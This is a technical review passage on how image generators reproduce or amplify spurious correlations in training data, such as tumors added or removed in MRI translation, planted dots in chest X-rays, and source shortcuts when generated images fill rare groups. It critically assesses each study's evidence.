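Attribute predictors can show that a sparrow moved to a lake now looks more like a duck, but they don't show why the generator changed it. To find out, researchers can choose a correlation, build it into the training data, and check whether it reappears in the generated images. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) compares the aligned share in the dataset with the aligned share in the generator's output. If the two are equal, the generator has copied the correlation, and if the output's share is higher, it has strengthened it. (Attribute amplification is different, because the training objective can cause it even between independent attributes.)

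A correlation can enter through the generator's training images or through a classifier that steers the generator. General-purpose generators are trained on images from the web, and nobody knows exactly which correlations those images contain.

### Adding and removing tumors

In an early demonstration, *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) trained networks to translate one type of brain MRI image (Flair) into another (T1). One was a CycleGAN, which learns from two collections of images without needing matched pairs. A *discriminator*, a second network trained to tell generated images from real ones, pushes the output to resemble the target collection. Training also penalizes differences between an original image and the result of translating it there and back.

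Half of the Flair images showed tumors. Cohen and colleagues varied the share of tumor images in the T1 collection from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points and trained a separate CycleGAN for each share. The share of translated images in which a classifier found a tumor rose with the share in the T1 collection, whereas a faithful translation would keep every tumor and add none. The CycleGAN trained with a tumor-free T1 collection removed tumors from sick patients' scans, and the one trained with only tumor images in that collection added tumors to healthy patients' scans.

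The classifier was only 80% accurate on test images, but a constant error rate would not produce a trend across eleven levels. The cycle-consistency loss, which penalizes differences between an original image and the version translated there and back, did not prevent the changes. A generator can remove a tumor and still hide enough information in the translated image to restore it when translating back.

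A simpler network, which learned from matched pairs by minimizing the average pixel error, had the least trouble. It failed mainly when its training images included no tumors. When trained only on tumor images, it could still translate healthy brains, because those images also show healthy tissue. The comparison between methods isn't quite fair, because only the target collection changed for the CycleGAN, while both collections changed together for the networks trained on pairs.

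The same pressure would be severe in the round-number bird example. Suppose someone trained a CycleGAN to turn pictures of birds on land into pictures of birds on water. The land collection has 950 landbirds and 50 waterbirds, and the water collection has 50 landbirds and 950 waterbirds. To match the water collection exactly, the generator would have to turn at least 900 of the 950 landbirds into waterbirds. Translating each class separately removes this pressure but leaves only 50 examples of landbirds on water.

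Cohen and colleagues advised against showing translated scans to doctors, but they did not want to discourage using them to train classifiers. This is safe only if nobody copies the original label to the translated scan. A scan that has lost its tumor but keeps the label "tumor" is a case of class corruption.

### How often rare combinations appear

Mikołajczyk, Majchrowska and Carrasco Limeros (2022), in *The (de)biasing effect of GAN-based augmentation methods on skin lesion images*, studied correlations that were already in the data. Photographs of skin lesions often contain black frames, rulers and hairs, and some of these are more common with malignant lesions. The researchers trained generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn by competing against a discriminator, and annotated 6,000 real and generated images by hand. One GAN learned both classes and took the class as input.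 The other approach used a separate GAN for each class. These are the counts per 1,000 images:

| Images | Frames, benign | Frames, malignant | Rulers, benign | Rulers, malignant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 57 | 251 | 211 | 287 |
| One GAN for both classes | 84 | 365 | 186 | 110 |
| One GAN per class | 78 | 381 | 94 | 41 |

Mikołajczyk and colleagues conclude that GANs amplify strong correlations and weaken small ones. The counts for frames only partly support this. Frames were about 50% more common in generated images of both classes, so the ratio between malignant and benign barely changed (4.4 in real images, 4.3 and 4.9 in generated ones). The correlation between frame and class did rise, from 0.27 to 0.34 and 0.36, because more images had frames. The frames also looked different, which the counts don't measure. Generated benign lesions had only faint vignettes or frames a few pixels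 wide, while malignant ones had large round frames or strong vignettes.

The conclusion doesn't hold for rulers, which were more common with malignant lesions in the real photographs but with benign lesions in the generated ones. Training a classifier on both kinds of image would therefore expose it to opposite correlations.

The effect on classifiers was hard to predict from these counts. Mikołajczyk and colleagues pasted frames into 7,530 test images and counted how many predictions changed. The average was 129 for a classifier trained on real images, 223 with added images from the shared GAN, and 59 with added images from the class-specific GANs, even though those images had the strongest correlation between frame and class. The number varied so much among the five frames that the drop to 59 may be partly chance.

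In *Breaking the Spurious Causality of Conditional Generation via Fairness Intervention*, Nam, Mo and colleagues (2022) measured how often GANs produce the rarer combination of class and attribute when given only the class. They used an attribute predictor to estimate that combination's share of real and generated images. The correlations were planted in Waterbirds and a set of digits colored red or green, and natural in CelebA.

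| Class | Rarer attribute | True share in real images | Predicted share in real images | Predicted share in generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond | male | 5.72% | 5.85% | 3.97% |
| Blond | eyeglasses | 1.66% | 1.85% | 0.88% |
| Low or high digit | rarer color | 20.00% | 20.00% | 0.16% |
| Waterbird | land | 5.03% | 8.72% | 5.52% |
| Landbird | water | 5.00% | 8.96% | 4.69% |

The share of blond men was about a third lower in the GAN's output than in its training data, and the share of blond people with glasses was about half as large. The drop was much larger for the colored digits, where the share with the rarer color fell from one in five to about one in 600.

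The predictor overestimates the rare backgrounds in real Waterbirds images, which may be why the Waterbirds figures look harmless next to the true shares. Its error rate would have to be about 4% to produce the 8.72%. If that rate is the same on both backgrounds and on generated images, only about 1.5% of the generated waterbirds are on land and about 0.3% of the generated landbirds are on water, so the generator would have strongly amplified the planted correlation. The assumption is shaky, though, because the generated birds were much less realistic than the generated faces, with FID scores of 45 and 25 compared with less than 2 for the faces.

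### Corrective sampling

A generator given only the class chooses the background itself, so the simplest repair is to generate many images and keep a balanced selection. Nam and colleagues call this *corrective sampling*. A discriminator estimates the probability $D(x)$ that an image $x$ is real, and an ideal discriminator satisfies

$$\frac{D(x)}{1 - D(x)} = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{gen}}(x)}.$$

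If the program keeps each image with probability proportional to this ratio, the selection follows the distribution of the real data. A second selection, using an attribute predictor, can then reach any desired balance.

Nam and colleagues used 4,000 images labeled for gender to try to make half of the generated blond people men. Corrective sampling alone raised the share of men from 4.0% to 38.5%, while only showing the GAN rare groups more often during training raised it to 18.2%. Using both raised it to 47.1%. This effectively meets the target, because the predictor used to measure these shares found 47.2% men in a reference set that was half men.

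The shortfall with sampling alone could come from the filter's mistakes. When there are 24 women for every man, a filter that mistakes 1% of the women for men lets in about one woman for every four men. Changing the training first makes these errors matter less because men are no longer so rare.

Raising the share of the rarer group also means discarding fewer images. If 4.0% of the images show men, a balanced selection has to discard at least 92% of all the images. At 18.2%, it has to discard 64%, and at the 0.16% found for the digits, more than 99.6%. If the generator never produces a landbird on water, selection can't balance the set.

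Nam and colleagues also have a version that needs no gender labels and aims only to match the real data. During training, it rewards the GAN for blond faces that a biased classifier fails to recognize as blond. Many of these faces are men, and the share of men rose from 3.97% to 6.13%. But the classifier can also fail to do so because the hair isn't blond, so a stronger reward might encourage class corruption.

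*Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction* (2026) points out that inpainting models also approximate the distribution of their training data and therefore reproduce its correlations. Even if a mask keeps a landbird unchanged, the model could still draw a duck beside it. The paper's method fine-tunes a trained diffusion model to correct it, instead of training a new one from scratch for each desired distribution.

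### Changing the class instead of the background

Reddy and colleagues planted correlations of 0.95 involving colors or textures in three sets of handwritten digits, then tested classifiers on digits without the correlations. Adding images from an ordinary conditional GAN to the training data lowered accuracy on all three sets: from 46.4% to 41.9%, from 43.3% to 30.7%, and from 28.3% to 17.5%. The GAN may have copied the correlations, but badly drawn digits could also explain the drops.

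Their own generator reduces the shortage of rare examples by changing a different attribute. Suppose nearly all 7s are red and someone needs 7s in other colors. Learning to recolor red 7s would require many examples of the missing images. The generator instead learns to turn other red digits into red 7s, for which it has plenty of target images, and then applies the same change to digits of other colors. Two fixed networks penalize the generator if the digit stays the same or the color changes.

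For the birds, this would mean training the generator only on pictures with land backgrounds to turn waterbirds into landbirds. It would have 950 landbirds as targets but still only 50 waterbirds to start from. The change would then have to work on waterbirds on water, a background absent from the generator's training.

With these images, accuracy rose to 65.6%, 92.4% and 77.7%. Some of the gain may come from an additional loss used to train the classifier. Reddy and colleagues also state that generating counterfactuals becomes harder as confounding increases. That is plausible, but their main experiments on digits fix the correlation at 0.95, so they don't measure the effect as Cohen and colleagues did by testing eleven different shares of tumors.

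### Using a copied correlation to find conflicting images

*Diffusing DeBias* (Ciranni, Pastore and colleagues, 2025) uses a biased generator on purpose, to help find the conflicting images in a dataset that has no labels for the spurious feature. A classifier that relies entirely on the background could find them, since it would get exactly those images wrong. But an ordinary classifier soon memorizes the conflicting images, as Sagawa and colleagues' ResNet50 did on Waterbirds, so it would classify them correctly on the training set.

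The method therefore keeps the classifier away from the real images:

1. Train a diffusion model on the biased dataset, with only the class as input.
2. Generate new images of each class, which will mostly be aligned.
3. Train a classifier on the generated images alone.
4. Run it on the real images, and mark an image as conflicting if the prediction is wrong and the loss is unusually high.

A method such as Group-DRO can then use the resulting groups to train a classifier, giving more weight to whichever group currently has the highest loss. Ciranni and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on four benchmarks.

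They argue that when at least 95% of the training images are aligned with the planted correlation, the diffusion model mostly learns the biased version of each class. Good benchmark results don't prove this, because the method could work even if the generator produced conflicting images as often as they appear in the training data. The classifier, trained on generated images, would still never have seen the real conflicting images, so it could not have memorized them unless the generator reproduced them.

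### Classifiers that pass on their own shortcuts

Some generators, guided by a classifier, change an image until the classifier assigns it to another class. These changes are meant to show which features the classifier relies on. In these experiments, the class should change and the spurious feature should stay, as with the chest drains in RadEdit.

In *Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Kumar, Fathi and colleagues (2023) planted a black dot with a radius of 9 pixels in the center of some chest X-rays. They write that they added it to 90% of the images of patients with pneumonia, but their counts (5,413 with the dot and 1,526 without) give 78%. About 10% of the healthy patients' images also had the dot. They trained an ordinary classifier and one with Group-DRO, then used each to guide a CycleGAN that turns images of sick patients into images of healthy ones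 and vice versa.

When the ordinary classifier guided the generator, the "healthy" versions of sick patients' images changed around the dot but little in the lungs. When a healthy patient's image already had a dot, the generator enlarged it to make the patient "sick". With the Group-DRO classifier, it left the dot almost unchanged and altered the lungs.

Kumar and colleagues measured this with a separate network $d$ that detects the dot. Their score is $|d(x) - d(x')|$, where $x$ is the original image and $x'$ the counterfactual. It is 1 if the dot appears or disappears and 0 if neither happens. The average was 0.80 with the ordinary classifier and 0.12 with Group-DRO. Structural similarity to the original was about 98% in both cases, so a standard check of preservation would not have revealed the difference.

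The CycleGAN's discriminators could also have led it to remove dots, because dots are rare in the healthy images it was trained to imitate. But both versions' discriminators were trained on the same images, so the classifier must account for most of the difference.

These counterfactuals are useful for explaining the ordinary classifier because they show that it relies on the dot. Training on them would make it rely on the dot even more. An X-ray that still shows pneumonia but has lost its dot would be labeled "healthy", which would teach the classifier to ignore the disease.

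Fathi, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *DeCoDEx*, tested this. They used a diffusion model and added a detector for the spurious feature. At each denoising step, the program adjusts the image to reduce a loss with three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_c \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda_d \mathcal{L}_{\text{det}} + \lambda_p \mathcal{L}_{\text{perc}}$$

The class term pushes the image toward the new class, the detector term keeps the dot present or absent as in the original, and the perceptual term keeps the image similar overall. The weights $\lambda$ balance the three terms. The detector is used only during generation, so neither the diffusion model nor the classifier needs retraining.

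The dot's status stayed the same in 98% of the counterfactuals with the detector and 26% without it. Fathi and colleagues then switched the disease to pleural effusion and added 200 counterfactuals of each kind to the training data. The table shows accuracy on X-rays that were real except for the planted dots.

| Training | Effusion, no dot | Healthy, dot | Effusion, dot | Healthy, no dot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
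| Ordinary | 2.2% | 8% | 97% | 100% |
| Ordinary, with unguided images | 0% | 16.6% | 98.5% | 100% |
| Ordinary, with detector-guided images | 12.1% | 53.1% | 90.6% | 98.0% |
| Group-DRO | 61.8% | 56.0% | 90% | 88.0% |
| Group-DRO, with unguided images | 8.0% | 33.0% | 97% | 98.9% |
| Group-DRO, with detector-guided images | 70.2% | 60.9% | 91.0% | 80.3% |

The unguided images did the most damage to Group-DRO, the classifier that had been working reasonably well. Its accuracy on effusions without a dot fell from 61.8% to 8.0%, probably because of wrong labels. The original training data had only 166 images of effusions without a dot, and many of the added images probably looked the same but were labeled "healthy". Images of healthy lungs with an added dot and the label "effusion" would likewise explain the fall from 56.0% to 33.0%.

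The detector-guided images helped, but an ordinary classifier still recognized only 12.1% of the effusions without a dot. The figure was 26.5% with 400 images instead of 200, and 81.6% with Group-DRO. The gains for healthy patients with a dot are less certain, because the test set included only 49 such patients.

Fathi and colleagues note that if a dataset has several hard-to-detect spurious features, the detector may block only some of them, and the generator can then use the others to change the classifier's prediction. They also note that the method makes small changes throughout the image. The perceptual term doesn't guarantee that other attributes stay the same, so they checked sex with a separate classifier, whose output changed by 0.08 on average.

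The detector can also be biased. In a second dataset, the spurious feature was real medical devices, such as pacemakers. The detector found them in 91.8% of the patients with both an effusion and a device, but in only 79.2% of the healthy patients with a device. The detector may have relied partly on signs of the disease, or the sick patients may have had more conspicuous devices.

### Beards on women's chins

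A classifier can also apply a spurious feature outside the group where it is useful, which can produce strange counterfactual images. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares its method with ACE, an earlier method that changes a face until a classifier labels it as old. ACE added dark patches to the chins of some women, which the researchers attribute to the correlation between age and beards among the men in the training data.

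The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is a few example images, with no count of how often the patches appear. ACE also uses a diffusion model to make the changes look natural, so the patches could come partly from that model. Training the classifier on images in which age and beards are independent would show whether the patches disappear.

Qiao and colleagues' remedy resembles DeCoDEx but doesn't require labels for the spurious feature. A network splits the classifier's internal features into a part that influences the label and a part that doesn't, on the assumption that the two are independent. The method then penalizes the generator for changing the second part. As they increased this penalty on edits to smiles, fewer counterfactuals changed the classifier's decision, and they conclude that many of the earlier successes had relied on spurious changes.

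When editing age in high-resolution faces, their method changed the classifier's decision in 96.2% of cases, compared with 63.5% for ACE. But by their measure of side effects, each edit also changed 5.3 other attributes on average, only slightly fewer than ACE's 5.7. Much of what accompanies age in the training data therefore seems to change with it, though some of it, such as gray hair, is a real consequence of age.

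### Correlations from web images

Researchers can't easily plant a correlation in a general-purpose generator, because training one takes too many images. One indirect approach is to test whether generated images reveal which dataset the generator learned from. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (Zeng, Yin and Liu, 2024) trained a network to tell which of three large collections of web images (YFCC, CC and DataComp) an image came from. The network was right 82.0% of the time on real images, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

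They then trained a separate diffusion model on each collection, without captions or labels, and repeated the test on generated images. Accuracy was 77.6%. This strongly suggests that diffusion models inherit recognizable properties of their training data. Still, the three models might also leave different artifacts, which the network could use to tell them apart.

The result is limited evidence about spurious features. The generators had no classes, so the test can't show whether they copied a correlation between class and background. The properties that distinguish the collections could be as simple as brightness, since YFCC's photographs are darker, and the average color of an image alone gave 48.5% accuracy. A model could also reproduce the share of lakes in its training data without reproducing the correlation between lakes and ducks.

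None of these three models was a general-purpose generator either. In another test, Zeng and colleagues used a ready-made generator, SDXL-Turbo, for all three collections and prompted it with captions of the real images. Accuracy was 58.1%. Since the generator was the same each time, the differences must have come from the captions, which gave 63.8% accuracy on their own. This shows that a prompt can carry differences between datasets into generated images, but not which correlations SDXL-Turbo learned from its own training data.

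More recent tests look for those correlations by using prompts that combine concepts in unusual ways. *Image Generation from Contextually-Contradictory Prompts* (2025) reports that diffusion models often fail when the concepts in a prompt conflict with associations from training. *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports the same problem with prompts such as "A shrimp made of steel", for which the images tended toward the common version.

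*Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (2026) adds a control by matching each of 113 rare pairs of concepts with a common pair. A vision-language model judges whether each image shows both concepts, correctly related. The generators did well on the common pairs and consistently worse on the rare ones, which makes it less likely that the failures come from a general inability to draw two things at once. However, some rare pairs may be inherently harder to draw, and the judge may be worse at recognizing combinations that were rare in its training data.

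A sparrow by a lake is far less unusual than a steel shrimp. GPT-Image-1 made nearly all the requested background changes in GIE-Bench, so a strong image editor will usually draw the lake. It may still alter the sparrow slightly, for example by making its bill more duck-like, and a test that checks only whether the sparrow and the lake are both present would miss this.

### How well planted correlations represent natural ones

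A planted correlation gives researchers a known cause. When Cohen and colleagues changed the share of tumors, the generator's output changed with it, leaving little doubt about the reason. With natural correlations, researchers can compare the output with the data, but they can't be sure which feature the generator responded to.

However, planted features are often unusually simple. The black dot always has the same size and position, and a detector can find it almost perfectly. Without detector guidance, the diffusion model in DeCoDEx preserved the dot's status in only 26% of cases, but it preserved the status of real medical devices in 76%. Similarly, the GAN in Nam and colleagues' study almost eliminated the rarer digit color but kept about two-thirds of the blond men, even though blond men were originally rarer than that color.

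The difference between planted and natural features isn't always this large. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, the ordinary classifier led the generator to change medical devices nearly as much as dots, with scores of 0.76 for devices and 0.80 for dots. The generator, the classifier and the strength of the correlation all affect the result, so a failure rate measured with dots can't serve as an estimate for devices or backgrounds.

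Simple features also make the remedies look easier than they are. DeCoDEx needs a detector, and corrective sampling needs an attribute predictor if the goal is a balanced set. Both are easy to train for a dot or a color. *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations* (2024) contrasts colors planted in digits with Hard ImageNet, which contains photographs of 15 object classes with strongly correlated backgrounds. The natural correlations were much harder to identify fully, and therefore harder to remove. For example, a filter might balance how often water appears across classes but leave glare or reeds correlated with one of them.

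Researchers can get closer to natural conditions by selecting real images so that a natural feature has a chosen correlation with the class. Kumar, Fathi and their colleagues did this with medical devices. The feature then varies as it does in practice. But patients with devices probably differ from other patients in other ways, such as age or posture during the X-ray, so selecting images by device also changes how those traits correlate with the class.

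## What controlled training runs show about generator artifacts

The earlier calculations showed that source and background together predict the class even when every edit is perfect. Whether this is harmful depends on how well networks can recognize the source and whether a classifier trained only on class labels learns to do so.

### How well networks recognize generated images

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, trained a ResNet-50 to distinguish real photographs from images made by one GAN, ProGAN. They used 720,000 images, half of them generated, and tested the network on ProGAN and ten other generators. They measured average precision, which is 100 for a perfect ranking and 50 for guessing. A version trained with a small share of its images blurred or compressed averaged 92.6 across the eleven generators. It also scored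 99.1 on StyleGAN2, which came out after they first wrote up their work. For most generators, the network's confidence had little to do with how good the images looked, so a person can't tell by eye which images a network would recognize.

Newer generators vary more in how easily detectors can recognize their images. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) compares twelve detectors on 33 generators. The best detector accuracy was 99.7% for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 95.2% for Nano Banana Pro, and only 76.4% for GPT-Image-2. In the round-number bird example with the rare groups filled up, a network that recognized the source 99.7% of the time could reach 97.1% accuracy without using any features of the bird, and one that recognized it 76.4% of the time could still reach 75.0%.

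These accuracies may understate how well a bird classifier could recognize generated images. The paper's retrained detectors were not trained on images from any of the 33 generators, whereas a bird classifier would train on images from the same generator it has to recognize. But a detector also has an advantage, because its training labels mark which images are generated. The bird classifier has only class labels, so it would learn to recognize an image's source only if that helped it predict the class.

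The number of generators also matters. According to *GenSyn10* (2026), a dataset for testing detectors, each family of generators leaves fundamentally different artifacts. If one generator produced all the added landbirds and another produced all the added waterbirds, the artifacts alone would be enough to identify the class of every generated image.

Edited photographs should be harder to recognize than fully generated ones, since much of the picture is real. Two of the test sets from 2019 come close to this case. One contains photographs that a network enlarged from low-resolution versions, and the other contains video frames with replaced faces. A detector trained without blurring or compression scored 93.6 and 98.2 on them. When half of the training images were blurred and half compressed, the scores fell to 63.9 and 66.3. Wang and colleagues explain that the enlarged photographs differ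 from real ones only in the finest detail, which blurring removes. They found no clear reason for the drop on faces. Blurring all the training images might therefore keep a classifier from telling which pictures were lightly edited, although it would also blur features the classifier needs, such as beaks.

### Old backgrounds hidden in new ones

An edited image can also contain a faint copy of the original. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained a CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network, $F$, turns photographs into maps, and another, $G$, turns maps into photographs. The usual CycleGAN penalty for failing to restore the original is

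$$\|G(F(x)) - x\| + \|F(G(y)) - y\|$$

Many photographs could match the same map, since a map doesn't show roof colors or individual trees. Yet the restored photographs were nearly identical to the originals. In one of them, a pattern of black dots on a white roof reappeared exactly, although the map showed the roof as solid gray. When Chu and colleagues increased the local contrast of the maps, faint variation appeared in areas that had looked flat.

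To find out what carried the information, they added noise to the maps before restoring the photographs. Fine-grained noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256 was enough to do nearly the maximum damage, and ordinary JPEG compression also destroyed the restored photograph. Smoother noise had little effect. Most of the information was therefore in a weak, fine-grained signal rather than in the visible map.

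They also pasted a tree into a photograph at two different places and recorded how the map changed each time. When they added both changes to the original map, $G$ produced a photograph with both trees. The changes to the map were faint and extended far beyond the spot where each tree stood.

A CycleGAN that turned forests into lakes could hide the forest in the same way. A person or a background predictor would classify the background as a lake, so the edit would count as a success. With one swapped copy per image, 95% of the copies that contain a hidden forest would have the label "landbird". In principle, the hidden forest adds no information for a network that can recognize generated images, because every generated lake replaced a forest. But simplicity bias could make the hidden forest easier to learn than the source shortcut, because it is a single feature, while the source shortcut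 requires combining source and background.

It is unclear whether an ordinary classifier would learn to detect such a signal. In the map experiment, $G$ trained together with $F$, and the signal needed to make $G$ produce a chosen photograph became weaker during training, so $G$ was becoming more sensitive to it. A bird classifier would not train together with the image generator. Chu and colleagues also attribute the effect to the penalty for failing to restore the original, and ready-made diffusion editors usually don't use that penalty.

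The result casts doubt on reversibility as a test of causal generators, because a copy of the original image hidden in the edited one would improve the score. Compressing the edited image before undoing the edit would be a simple way to check for such a copy.

Compression could also remove hidden copies from training images, but it doesn't remove all artifacts. When Wang and colleagues trained a detector with blurred or compressed images, it still recognized ProGAN images perfectly after the same processing.

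### Generated images first, real images second

Qraitem and colleagues train a classifier in two stages, first on a balanced set of generated images and then on the biased real ones. Because neither stage mixes real and generated images, the difference between them can't help the classifier predict the label.

Qraitem and colleagues used three datasets. In CelebA-HQ, the classifier predicts whether a person is smiling, and the spurious feature is gender. In UTK-Face, it predicts gender, and the spurious feature is age. In SpuCo Animals, it distinguishes landbirds, waterbirds, small dogs and big dogs, and the spurious feature is the background, which is land or water for birds and indoors or outdoors for dogs. They removed images that conflicted with the spurious correlation until 90%, 95%, 97%, 99% or 99.9% of the remaining images matched it. For SpuCo Animals, the lowest share was 95%.

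Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced the generated images, and the classifier was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Every scheme used the same number of generated images, the number needed to fill up the rare groups. The table gives percent accuracy on SpuCo Animals, averaged over the levels of bias. "All groups" is the average accuracy over the groups.

| Training | Worst group, real images | All groups, real images | Worst group, generated images | All groups, generated images |
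|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 30.6 | 68.1 | | |
| Generated images only | 51.2 | 77.0 | | |
| Rare groups filled up | 59.5 | 75.6 | 68.7 | 82.5 |
| Balanced set added | 48.9 | 76.8 | 80.7 | 91.1 |
| Generated first, then real | 72.6 | 83.4 | 89.2 | 96.3 |
| Real first, then generated | 59.6 | 82.8 | | |

Two-stage training, which starts with generated images, beat both mixed schemes on worst-group accuracy, by 13.1 points over filling up the rare groups and by 23.7 points over adding a balanced set. On UTK-Face, worst-group accuracy was 36.5% with the rare groups filled up, 40.2% with a balanced set added, and 56.2% with two stages. The advantage also held with a vision transformer, a different type of network from the ResNet-50. Its worst-group accuracy on CelebA-HQ was 54.2% without generated images, 64.9% and 60.1% with the two mixed schemes, and 82.8% with two stages.

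### How much of the gain comes from separating the sources

These results fit the theory that mixed training creates a source shortcut, but they also show that classifiers didn't rely on it completely. Filling up the rare groups nearly doubled worst-group accuracy compared with training on real images alone, from 30.6% to 59.5%. A classifier that relied only on the shortcut would have shown no improvement, because it would still apply the old background rule to every real image. Filling up the rare groups also did better than adding a balanced set, even though it leaves the stronger source shortcut, but the two results have uncertainties of 8.2 and 5.8 points, so it isn't certain which scheme is better.

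Accuracy on generated images also points to partial reliance. Background doesn't predict class among the generated images in the balanced set, so a classifier that treated the two sources completely separately should do about as well on generated images as the two-stage classifier, and about as badly on real images as one trained only on real images. The classifier trained on the balanced set had lower worst-group accuracy than the two-stage classifier on generated images (80.7% compared with 89.2%) and higher worst-group accuracy than the real-only classifier on real images (48.9% compared with 30.6%). It seems to have applied some of the background rule to generated images and some of what it learned from generated images to real ones.

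When generated images are used to fill the rare groups, a classifier that relies on the source shortcut should misclassify generated landbirds on land, because all the generated landbirds in training were on water. The published averages can't confirm this because they don't show which generated images the classifier got wrong.

Reversing the order of the stages also keeps the sources separate, but it reached only 59.6%, about the same as filling up the rare groups, so separation alone can't explain the full gain. Qraitem and colleagues suggest that a classifier trained last on generated images overfits to them. With the reversed order, the average over all groups was only 0.6 points lower than with the usual order, so the loss was mostly in the worst group.

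On CelebA-HQ, they also varied the images used in the first stage:

| First stage | Worst group | All groups |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.9 | 81.2 |
| Generated images with the same bias as the real ones | 69.6 | 84.4 |
| Generated images from prompts that don't mention gender | 77.6 | 86.4 |
| Balanced generated images | 82.3 | 88.6 |

Biased pretraining accounts for 10.7 of the 23.4 points gained, probably because the extra faces helped the network learn what a smile looks like before it saw the real data. Balance can't explain this part of the gain, since the generated images had the same bias. Avoiding a mixture of sources can't explain it either, because training on real images alone avoids that too. The remaining 12.7 points show the value of balance, but not what would have happened if the same images had been mixed in with the real ones.

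The two-stage method also sometimes used a lower *learning rate*, which controls how much the network changes at each step. In the second stage, the rate was as low as $10^{-8}$ on SpuCo Animals and $10^{-9}$ on the face datasets, while the lowest rate listed for the other schemes was $10^{-7}$. A network that changes so slowly may keep much of what it learned from the balanced images because it has little chance to learn the bias. This could be a good way to train, but it is a different explanation from the absence of a source shortcut.

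An experiment in the appendix comes closer to testing the effect of the source directly, although it was designed to study image quality. Qraitem and colleagues pixelated, blurred and added noise to the generated UTK-Face images, which must have made them very easy to recognize as generated. Worst-group accuracy fell by 7.0 points when the generated images filled up the rare groups, by 7.3 points when they were added as a balanced set, and by 5.6 points in two-stage training, where the source can't serve as a shortcut. Most of the loss therefore probably came from poorer image quality. However, the source may already have been so easy to recognize that making it more obvious had little effect. The uncertainties for mixed training are also large, up to 12.8 points.

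Qraitem and colleagues narrowed the gap by combining mixed training with methods that give more weight to neglected groups, such as Group-DRO, and treating real and generated images as separate groups. With a balanced set added, this raised average worst-group accuracy over the three datasets from 52.6% to 69.0%, close to the 70.3% of two-stage training alone. Such an improvement would be expected if the source shortcut had been lowering accuracy in mixed training. But Group-DRO also counteracts the background correlation, much of which remains after adding a balanced set. Repeating the runs with groups that ignore the source would show how much of the improvement comes from separating real and generated images.

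The remaining evidence comes from the classifiers' internal features, which Qraitem and colleagues plotted in two dimensions. Real and generated images formed separate clusters after mixed training but were closer together after two-stage training. This suggests that the mixed classifiers could distinguish real images from generated ones, but a network can represent a difference without using it to choose a label. For example, its features may separate dark photographs from bright ones even if brightness has no effect on its predictions.

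They also made saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most affect a prediction. For a generated dog with three toes instead of four, the mixed classifiers focused on the toes, and the two-stage classifier did not. In a real photograph, the mixed classifiers focused on a man's feet and the floor. These examples come from only a few images at the highest level of bias. Saliency maps are also poorly suited to finding faint artifacts spread over the whole image, because no single region stands out.

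### Adding artifacts in measured doses

Artifacts can make training images worse even when they reveal nothing about the class. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (Geng, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) measured this kind of damage by comparing images generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5 with real images from that model's own training data. A simple classifier using CLIP's features correctly identified 64.9% of the aircraft in a test set before CLIP was trained further. Accuracy rose to 68.7% after CLIP was trained on 139,000 generated images of aircraft, and to 82.7% after it was trained on the same number of real ones instead.

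To see how much of the gap was due to artifacts, they used SDEdit to pass the real images through the generator at ten strengths, from 0.1 to 1, and then trained on the altered images. At low strengths, the altered images look nearly the same to a person but contain the generator's traces.

Even the lowest strength reduced accuracy on aircraft, while accuracy on ImageNet, whose classes are mostly broader, held up until a strength of 0.5. From about 0.6, the generator began to alter engines and wheels, so any further loss of accuracy could come from class corruption as well as artifacts. At 0.5, the altered aircraft images were still clearly better for training than images generated from scratch, which suggests that much of the gap comes from wrong content rather than artifacts.

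The experiment can't distinguish traces the generator added from fine detail it lost. Geng and colleagues had to use a prompt with the class name because an empty one gave incoherent images. The prompt may have made each aircraft look more like the generator's typical version of its class.

A source shortcut can't explain the losses, since every training image in a run went through the generator at the same strength. In another experiment, Geng and colleagues added generated images to the full set of real aircraft images, and accuracy fell below that of the real images alone. If accuracy fell similarly on Waterbirds, damaged images could explain the whole loss, so the fall alone wouldn't establish a source shortcut.

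A CLIP filter is unlikely to catch the flaws in generated images. The generated images had CLIP scores for their class names as high as those of the real images, or higher. Three obviously wrong pictures of flutes scored between 0.263 and 0.285, while 0.249 was enough to place a real image in the top 30% for flutes.

### A direct test for a source shortcut

The same procedure could show whether a classifier uses the source, if researchers applied it to test images instead of training images:

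1. Train a classifier on real images, with generated ones filling up the rare groups.
2. Pass real test images through the same generator at a low strength, so that the bird and the background stay the same.
3. Compare the classifier's predictions before and after.

If the classifier relies on whether an image is real or generated, passing real images through the generator should raise its accuracy when the bird and background conflict and lower it when they match. The classifier would label a real landbird on water "waterbird", following the old background rule. After the pass, it would treat the same picture as generated and correctly label it "landbird". A waterbird on water would go from right to wrong. Ordinary image damage might reduce accuracy on both groups, but it would be unlikely to improve accuracy on conflicting images by much.

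A classifier trained only on real images would provide a baseline, because any changes in its predictions must come from the altered pictures. Researchers would also need to check that a detector trained on the generated training images recognizes the altered test images, because lightly altering an image with the generator might leave weaker artifacts than generating one from scratch. If so, unchanged predictions would prove little.

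Researchers could also test for the shortcut during training. Waterbirds pictures are collages, so researchers can easily build a training set with equal numbers of each bird class on each background. One run would pass only the conflicting images through the generator, and another would pass a random half of every group. Both runs would use the same birds and the same number of altered images, but only in the first would source and background together reveal the class. Qraitem and colleagues ran neither test, so their evidence for the shortcut remains indirect.

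### Using the same generator for every image

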